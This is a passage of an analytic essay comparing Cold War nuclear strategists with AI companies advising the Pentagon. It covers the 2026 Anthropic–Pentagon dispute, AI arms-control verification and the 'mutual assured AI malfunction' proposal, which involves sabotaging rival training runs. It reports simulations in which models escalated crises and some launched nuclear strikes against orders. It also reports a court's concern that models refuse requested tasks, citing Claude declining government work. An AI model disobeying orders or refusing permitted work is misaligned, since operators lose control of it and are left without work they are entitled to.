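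Wilson traces "deterrence" to criminology, where an English writer coined the noun in the 1850s for the effect of punishment on would-be criminals. Brodie did not use the word in his 1946 essays. Senator Brien McMahon, who had run the criminal division of the Justice Department, brought it into the nuclear debate in September 1951. McMahon wanted thousands of atomic weapons because he thought they would be cheaper than conventional forces. Dulles, another lawyer, compared aggressors to burglars, and Kaufmann wanted to "fit the punishment to the crime". Wilson thinks "stability" was also a metaphor from outside strategy.

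The history of the word "deterrence" weakens the claim that RAND taught Washington to think about deterrence. A senator was using the word to demand more bombs in the year that Wohlstetter began work on the bases. Although RAND borrowed the word, it can still describe something real, and the calculations about silos and warheads do not depend on it.

Wilson's second charge is about money. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025) summarises his finding that the scientists who advised the government and warned the public were also developing weapons for private companies and federal projects. They usually criticised weapons on technical grounds that implied a need for more research. Technology researcher Matias (2026) writes in *Strange Stability*, an account of the book, that Wilson uses private letters and financial records to show that some of this consulting was secret. Wilson also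 argues that rules on conflicts of interest ended up protecting the advisers from scrutiny.

Wilson calls the policy that resulted "development without deployment". An adviser who opposes building a missile defence but supports research on it can appear restrained while his laboratory or client keeps its contract. If the research succeeds, it may produce a better weapon, which would be harder to refuse. The major agreements fit this description fairly well, since the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests and the ABM Treaty allowed a good deal of research.

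The difficulty of verification could also explain this pattern. Satellites can photograph missile sites but not work done indoors, so governments that distrust each other will find it easier to limit deployment than research. This explanation is incomplete, because flight tests are visible too. In 1969, Gerard Smith and other arms controllers did propose stopping MIRV tests, which would have ended the weapon's development before anyone deployed it. Wilson therefore exaggerated, at least on MIRVs, when he told the Harvard Gazette that the scientists always wanted more research.

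His third charge is that arms control displaced disarmament. Newspapers and protesters relied on the scientists for facts, and the scientists shifted the argument from whether to have the weapons to which weapons were stable. Publishers Weekly says some of the scientists were hostile to anyone who wanted to abolish the weapons. One of them told a student protester in 1974 that he did not think finding ways to kill people was "necessarily bad for society".

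It is less clear that American leaders had a serious disarmament policy for arms control to crowd out. Saville Davis, a journalist who contributed to Brennan's 1961 book, wrote that they had for years pretended to work for disarmament they did not want. If he was right, arms control mainly replaced a pretence. Wilson could answer that campaigners can press a government to do what it pretends to support, and that the strategists made it respectable to drop the pretence.

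### The quarrel over Bethe and Garwin

In January 2026 Wilson published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, who had written a famous attack on missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. According to Matias, Wilson's book describes how the two first submitted a draft supporting the system, how the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it, and how both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Before Wilson's work, most writers had admired them. Garwin and von Hippel, in their obituary of Bethe in *In Memoriam*, called him a "citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race".

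The article drew several replies, including one from Garwin's son Tom. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, is by a historian of nuclear policy, who checked Wilson's evidence against the documents and made these objections:

- In 1960 the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be" valid arguments on one side of a question about an early missile defence, and Wilson reported that there "were".
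- A 1965 report by a panel of advisers recommended more design work. Wilson quoted it but left out a warning on its third page that deployment might be to the "long-term net disadvantage of the United States".
- In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator opposing Safeguard, and stated in the letter that he had helped to develop the concepts behind it.
- There seems to be no firm evidence that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952.

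Bernstein suggests that the 1965 report was a compromise by a panel that was uneasy about missile defence and gave its supporters some research money instead of the deployment they wanted. Wilson describes the same recommendation as "development without deployment", so the report alone is not enough to tell which of them is right about the panel's motive.

The objections greatly weaken the case against Garwin. He told a hundred senators in a letter that he had worked on a system, so he was not hiding his work, though the letter said little about anyone's fees. The objections weaken the case against Bethe less. Bernstein does not deny that Bethe had a financial involvement with defence contractors, but asks why Wilson assumes that it shaped Bethe's opinions. Nobody else can check for now, because the government has closed Bethe's papers on national security grounds. Bernstein was also answering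 an article about two physicists, and most of the book's argument about stability does not depend on them.

### Capture or sincere agreement

An adviser who takes an institution's money and supports its policy may have been swayed by the money or may have held that opinion all along. We can't tell which from the contract alone. Cases where the adviser's stated principles conflicted with the sponsor's interests would be better evidence. RAND put its principles ahead of its sponsor's interests when it told SAC that its overseas bases were dangerously vulnerable. Schelling's willingness to see Soviet missiles well protected also went against the Air Force's interests.

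Historians can also look for changes of opinion soon after a contract began, and compare what advisers said in private with what they said in public. Wilson's story about the *Scientific American* draft is evidence for that comparison, which is why the closed archive matters so much.

A third comparison is between experts with government ties and experts without them. The physicist Ralph Lapp, who according to Time was free to speak out because he had cut all his connections with government projects, opposed missile defence. So did Bethe, who had kept his connections. Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke in public or consulted part-time for the government on defence were against it. Bethe and Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, disagreed about the test ban, though both had worked in the weapons laboratories.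 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* concluded in 1962 that such opinions were honest but rested on political judgement.

This counts against any theory that money decided which weapons the experts supported. It is weaker evidence against Wilson's claim that paid experts agreed on continuing research, whatever they thought about deployment. Testing that claim would require comparing the two groups' views on research budgets.

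Sincere experts can still give a sponsor biased advice. Suppose that 100 analysts start out evenly divided over a weapon, and each year the sponsor renews the contracts of 90 per cent of those who favour it and 60 per cent of those who do not. After five years about 30 supporters and 4 opponents remain. Nearly nine in ten now favour the weapon, though nobody has changed his mind or said anything he did not believe. RAND's work in Vietnam somewhat resembled this, since Gouré's findings attracted the funding, although some of his critics stayed on the payroll for years. Records of who got a second contract would reveal this kind of capture, but a search for secret payments would miss it.

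### Campaigners and independent scientists

People without contracts or clearances did much to bring about both of the period's main treaties. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and was not drawn to a halt in testing. Knopf found that protest in the United States and abroad forced Eisenhower's administration to give testing priority. Campaigners can also help a sympathetic president get a treaty through the Senate.

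Marchers against Sentinel shouted "No bombs in the backyard!", according to Time's *Shelving the Safeguard*. Many feared that the interceptors' nuclear warheads might explode by accident. David Inglis, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory, argued in a magazine that the danger deserved serious consideration, but Bethe told reporters that he was not worried about Sentinel's safety. The protesters helped to defeat the system partly with an argument that Bethe, its most eminent critic, rejected. The experts preferred the theory of stability, which probably would not have drawn large crowds to protest.

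The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded after the war, also opposed Nixon's version of the system in its March 1969 newsletter. In the same issue, the federation wondered whether it had grown fat and lazy, since it had about ten times as much money as in its first decade but did less (Federation of American Scientists, 1969).

Peace Magazine's obituary *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* says that opposition in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate the 1972 treaty. This slightly overstates the suburbs' role, because Johnson had proposed talks before the protests began.

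### What went with influence

Governments most readily adopted measures that also helped the sponsor. RAND's basing plan saved SAC money, and commanders in Europe accepted locks to get more weapons. SAC had no such incentive to put a real code on its Minuteman missiles.

Access to secrets helped the analysts win arguments, as Wohlstetter did against Blackett, and made them hard to contradict. By 1969 this advantage had shrunk, because many of Safeguard's opponents had recently held clearances themselves. Governments could also withdraw access, as later advisers knew from the case of Robert Oppenheimer. Von Hippel (2024) recalls in *Not just Oppenheimer* that Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, lost his position as an adviser in 1954 after recommending against the hydrogen bomb.

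The analysts could persuade the Air Force with secret reports, but they had to publish to give senators, allies and Soviet scientists a common vocabulary. The book version of the *Daedalus* issue sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. RAND's Vietnam studies show the harm in not publishing. David Mozingo's forecast of an offensive helped nobody while it was held up in review.

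Ideas influenced policy fastest when the people who held them took government jobs. Kaufmann had been arguing against massive retaliation since 1954, and he helped rewrite the war plan within months of his colleagues' arrival in the Pentagon. Such influence depended on a patron's support, and it ended when McNamara saw what a strategy of sparing cities would cost. Having friends in office did not help when they could not use the advice, as happened with RAND's first report on the Viet Cong.

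Agreements with an enemy also needed people on the other side who could understand the reasoning behind them. By 1969 Soviet scientists had spent five years discussing missile defence with Americans, and some had influence with their own government. The delegates at Geneva in 1958 had held no such discussions beforehand, and in Vietnam American officials used bombing to send signals to leaders with whom they had hardly any regular contact.

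The arms controllers had nearly all these advantages when they tried to stop MIRVs. They knew the classified information, had published for a decade, had Soviet colleagues who understood the problem, and had an ally in Gerard Smith, who headed the arms control agency. But a ban offered Nixon and Kissinger nothing they wanted, and the tests continued.

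## AI companies and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

The Air Force created RAND to advise it, whereas frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, came to the Pentagon to sell a product. Two of them first dropped restrictions on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, Google had promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It deleted that promise in February 2025.

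Anthropic sold to the military early and wrote limits into its terms. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was the first frontier model on classified government networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The office wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for combat and office work.

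### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic's terms are public because the company later sued. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human intentions, running safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and making customers accept a usage policy. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, whose safeguard could only record risk scores, which Anthropic never saw. The policy for Pentagon users was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention.

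Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. The limits did not trouble the Pentagon at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which turned a demand on one company into a rule for all of them. (The administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

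Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Much of his argument was technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also said that dropping the limits would betray the purpose for which he and his colleagues had founded the company. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

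Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

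### The sanctions

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power to impose a ban that broad.

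The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. The next day he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. Any other supplier could see that refusing a contract term might cost far more than losing the contract.

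OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei wrote in an internal post that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon was "safety theater". The post leaked, and Anthropic apologised for it. If the Pentagon followed Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's contract permits any lawful use, whatever technical safeguards it includes. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

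### Whether a supplier should set the rules

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same case more calmly in a post that MeriTalk quoted, saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance, but neither controls a private firm's usage policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected to letting a vendor that the military relies on keep control over lawful uses of its product.

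Michael offered one piece of evidence that the limits would have affected operations. He stated that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the government's complaint was reasonable on this point, because an officer who has to call a company during an attack needs its permission.

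That argument is much less convincing against the limits themselves. The Pentagon could read them before it signed. Anthropic said that operational decisions were the military's job and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Anthropic also had no veto, because the Pentagon could replace it with another supplier, and did.

The Pentagon also said it did not want to do what Anthropic had ruled out. WFMD quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On that account, the limits would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do. The Pentagon could answer that accepting even a harmless limit concedes that a company may set limits, and that the next one might not be harmless. But Amodei worried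 that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, and a promise to obey the law did not address that. Only Congress could settle the issue properly, because a clause in one company's contract binds one customer until the contract ends.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. Judge Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion order. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

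The final rulings also conflicted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-to-one majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The account of the majority's reasoning below comes from *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
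|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A 2010 provision on buying for national security systems | The supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Was Claude a risk? | No more than any other "black box" model | Yes, with "ample support" in the evidence |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term it thought essential |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing before the sanctions | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a chance to reply |
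| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Left the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in force |

Lin had good grounds for doubting the government's account of the danger. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It can update Claude only by supplying a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Michael first said under oath that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in future updates. By the summer, government lawyers were warning of "poisoned" updates.

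The majority in Washington worried instead that a model might fail on its own. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Lin's finding about access does not resolve this concern, because a model that Anthropic has trained to refuse certain tasks could refuse one at a bad moment without anyone at the company intervening. The majority noted that Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users requested. One known case was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Every company's model refuses some tasks, and testing before use should catch many of these refusals. The risk is a good reason to test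 models thoroughly, but it does little to justify treating Anthropic as a saboteur.

Both courts left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. Lin wrote that this was undisputed, and her order did not require the department to buy Claude. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore not restore the two limits. It would protect a company that refuses the government's terms from punishment beyond losing the business.

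Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. Vincent reports that they argued the ruling governs every such designation in the country, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole jurisdiction over them. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA likewise warned of uncertainty for all contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the court had not decided by 20 November but that a rehearing was likely.

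Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October and were already using frontier models tuned for the military. The Pentagon withdrew Claude more than a month after its deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

### What contracts, advice and argument changed

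Anthropic's contract terms banned two uses for about two years. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether the ban changed what the military did, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests. The closest thing to a test came when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. Michael cited this as a reason for distrust, but he identified no step Anthropic took to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

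The bargaining changed the companies' rules more than the Pentagon's. Google and OpenAI had given up their general bans before they won the 2025 agreements, and Anthropic offered to drop most of what remained of its own. The Pentagon at first accepted a supplier's limits, then forbade them in all new AI contracts. Hegseth gave that order while his officials were negotiating with Anthropic, so the company's resistance may have hastened it.

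Technical advice had more effect, though mainly on what the government uses AI for. In April 2026, while the Pentagon still excluded Anthropic, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was releasing for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using it that month. Officials evidently trusted Anthropic's engineers on software flaws. Amodei told Hegseth that, in his technical judgement, Claude was not reliable enough for weapons. Hegseth did not dispute this but kept his demand.

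Some company staff have also offered governments ideas about military AI in general. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, by two OpenAI researchers and two Berkeley scholars (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), proposed that states share the results of safety tests on their models, so that a government could more credibly explain an accident as a malfunction. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was narrower, and the proposal played no visible part in it.

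Arguing in public won Anthropic a good deal of support. Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs on its side in Washington, including employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, while one person, Thayer, filed for the government. The dispute also led Parnell to state publicly that the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. Critics can quote that statement if the Pentagon's practice changes, but it is not binding. If Lin was right about the motive for the sanctions, speaking out also seriously harmed Anthropic. She pointed out that Hegseth first threatened sanctions after the dispute had reached the newspapers, and that he and Trump imposed them the day after Amodei's public refusal.

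The voluntary agreements of late 2026 do not fill the gap. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, six companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in December. Those promises cover how a company checks its own models, not what the Pentagon does with a model it has bought. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but the United States did not, so it places no obligation on the Pentagon.

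## Whether AI companies could play the strategists' part in rules for military AI

Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon through a contract and lost the customer. RAND's strategists had no contract terms to enforce, but they explained a danger to officials who had not fully understood it, and some officials acted on the explanation. Several writers think people who build or study AI could do the same for its military uses.

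### The case for the comparison

In 2019 Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher then at the University of Copenhagen, drew three lessons for military AI from the history of nuclear weapons. Shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and an organised "epistemic community" of experts can get arms control started. The third lesson is that complicated systems have "normal accidents", which arise from the way their parts interact and which no operator can rule out. He therefore thought promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI were largely inadequate.

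Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at an American government laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that diplomats cannot write rules for military AI alone because nobody has yet defined what to measure. When a 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile and allowed another that looked the same from outside, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can yet show that an AI model will not escalate a crisis, and they think AI researchers will have to develop one. They borrow Adler's idea of expert communities and even suggest that AI systems might join such communities.

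In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) give the companies themselves a larger part. A company's decision about how to release a model can change the risks from nuclear and biological weapons faster than governments can write rules. In April 2026 the three scholars' institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. Several leading AI companies have endorsed further meetings, which Shaw and his co-authors hope will do for AI what the Pugwash conferences did for nuclear weapons.

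All three arguments depend mainly on what the experts know. Unlike RAND, an AI company also has a product to sell.

### Advice from a supplier

AI companies have the conflict of interest that RAND escaped when it separated from Douglas Aircraft. RAND risked the Air Force's goodwill when Wohlstetter told SAC that its bases were vulnerable, but it had no bombers to sell. An AI company gains business by vouching for its model and loses business by telling the Pentagon that the model is unfit for a task, so officers have more reason to believe its warnings than its assurances.

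Even a company's warnings can be self-serving, because calling its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Matias suspects that "safety" may be a word AI insiders can define to suit themselves, as "stability" was for nuclear experts. Defenders of the companies can answer that the nuclear experts also had commercial ties, some of which Wilson found were hidden, whereas everybody knows that OpenAI sells AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who remembers the strategists as disinterested scholars, but it does not make a supplier's advice more reliable.

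AI companies can build the safeguards they propose, which RAND could not. Iklé proposed a coded lock, but engineers at Sandia had to build it. An AI company can train a model to refuse a task, or design it to record who asked for what. This makes the companies more like the weapons laboratories than like RAND. But Sandia's lock went into the weapons in Europe because Kennedy ordered it, and a company's safeguard likewise needs a customer who wants it.

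The Pentagon can also turn to other AI companies. The Air Force could have ended RAND's contract, but it had no comparable organization with years of access to its plans. The Pentagon had several alternatives to Claude. If four companies could do a job and each had an even chance of refusing it, the chance that all four would refuse is one in 16. It is probably lower in practice, because each company knows that a rival will take the work.

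Companies are in a stronger position when they warn of a fault that all their models share. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five models from several developers played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a later test of 12 newer models, better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some models launched nuclear strikes against orders. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and simulated crises are very different from real military command. But if current models behave in the same way, the Pentagon will not solve the problem by changing supplier, and it could not easily dismiss a joint warning from all its suppliers as one company's politics.

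### What inspectors could count

Satellites could count missile launchers for the 1972 agreements because launchers are large and stay in place. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) found that past agreements worked best when the weapon had little military value, the rule was simple, each side could check on the other and few countries had to agree. AI fits most of these conditions poorly. It has many uses, and the same software can sort mail or choose targets.

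Lamberth and Scharre still think governments could ban particular uses, but their examples show that the rules would need careful wording. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany could claim to be within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. For AI, Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules about things an inspector can see, such as the size and payload of an autonomous weapon.

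Inspectors could count computer chips, since training the most capable models takes thousands of advanced ones, housed in buildings that use a great deal of power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computing. To check a declaration, an inspector would need to see how the chips were connected and used, and would also learn how fast the other country could mobilise its computers in an emergency. The inspected country would therefore restrict access, which would leave the other side less sure that it wasn't cheating and lead that side to demand more access.

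The nuclear powers never fully solved this problem. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete test ban, but the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from seismology. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

A limit on computing would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that only just requires a declaration today would take an eighth as much computing to train in three years, and nobody would have to declare it. Companies can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run by giving it more computing when it is used.

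Counting chips also would not show how an army used a finished model. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have reported a violation of its own terms. AI companies know a great deal that would help governments monitor training, but much less that would help them monitor how armies use AI in war.

### A common danger and people to discuss it with

American and Soviet leaders both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but people who worry about AI do not agree on one event to prevent. Shaw and colleagues describe one camp that fears human extinction and another that fears a terrorist with an AI-designed germ, and they think most of the practical work lies between the two. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments would adopt confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make each side's behaviour easier to predict) only if they saw the risks the same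 way.

Some analysts reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful, which is also why governments are investing in it. Such expectations affect what officials are willing to do. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. A company that tells investors its next model will decide the contest between nations may therefore make restraint harder, whatever its safety staff say.

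The contrast with the nuclear age is smaller than it looks. At Geneva in 1958, both delegations feared nuclear war and still could not agree on what to discuss. Governments can also share an interest in preventing accidents while disagreeing about everything else. Military AI may provide better evidence than nuclear strategy did. Matias cites a naval officer's argument that physicists had unusual influence because nobody used their weapons, so officials had to rely on forecasts. Officers use AI every day, so they need theorists less to imagine its failures, and they can collect records of real failures, which Schelling never had.

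The lack of contact with Chinese experts is a more serious difference. By 1969 Soviet and American scientists had been discussing missile defence for five years. Some unofficial meetings on AI do take place. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant writes that Chinese and American experts have quietly continued to discuss loss of control, cyber attacks and the meaning of technical terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules, and describes this kind of research exchange as what survived a political freeze.

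Universities and institutes can hold such meetings more easily than companies can. The companies compete with their Chinese counterparts, and in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of training models on the output of American models. An American company that shared its test methods with those firms would have to justify the decision to officials in Washington.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

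The best-known attempt to apply nuclear theory to AI, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), came partly from industry. Hendrycks is a safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, a data company that has worked for the Pentagon. Their paper is about AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They believe that a country with the only such system could dominate the rest, and that no great power would wait for a rival to build one.

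"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that the great powers watch each other's AI projects and sabotage any bid for dominance. A government might first secretly corrupt a rival's training run and, if that failed, even attack its data centres. Since each side would know that the other could do this, neither would try for dominance. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that Brennan had mocked as MAD.

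Both theories rely on fear of what the other side will do, but a second-strike force retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM a government attacks first to stop its rival from finishing an AI project. Mazarr objects in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

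Wohlstetter spent years trying to make bombers and missiles harder to destroy, whereas MAIM requires data centres to stay easy to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the data centres' security would have to be strong enough to keep the models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what was going on and interfere.

Ellsberg's critical risk is, in this case, the estimated chance of a rival's success above which a government should try sabotage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the government loses 100 units if its rival gets superintelligence first, and 30 units from the rival's retaliation if it tries sabotage. If sabotage always works, the critical risk is 30 per cent. If better protection defeats half of all attempts, it rises to 60 per cent. By the reasoning RAND applied to bombers, the second case is safer, since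 a doubtful report is less likely to start a conflict. But MAIM needs something closer to the first case, because a threat of sabotage that will probably fail does not deter anyone from racing.

RAND analysts published their first criticism of the proposal in the month it appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr repeats their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each country would also watch the other's progress with a suspicion "verging on paranoia" and have no obvious point at which to act.

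Other critics focus on what a government would need to know. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, adds that governments would have to notice a dangerous project early enough for sabotage to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would restrain leaders only if they already believed in it, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make any such balance temporary. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions the motive for sabotage. A country that fell behind in AI could probably still protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate, so it need not see its rival's lead as a threat to its survival.

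Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the race to superintelligence would create these tensions with or without MAIM. RAND's game-theory study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives them some support. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. That model has only one round, whereas real governments have to keep dealing with each other.

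Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments will be tempted to sabotage a rival that seems close to dominance, but that does not mean governments should keep their own data centres exposed to make sabotage easier. Mazarr instead wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their computers so that an attack would achieve little. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, and his plan would be less reassuring if it arrived in one jump.

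### What would resemble a weapon lock or a hotline

Weapon locks and the hotline did not require either government to trust the other. The nearest equivalent for AI is a rule that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in November 2024, and it is one of seven principles from the Asilomar meeting. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed everything about AI from the conference's draft, and that the conference then failed to agree on a final document.

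A government can keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons without waiting for its rival to do the same, just as Kennedy could order locks. But a lock physically stops a weapon from arming, while an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends isn't really in charge. Fujimoto and Benz recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had reason to distrust the system, but another officer might have believed it.

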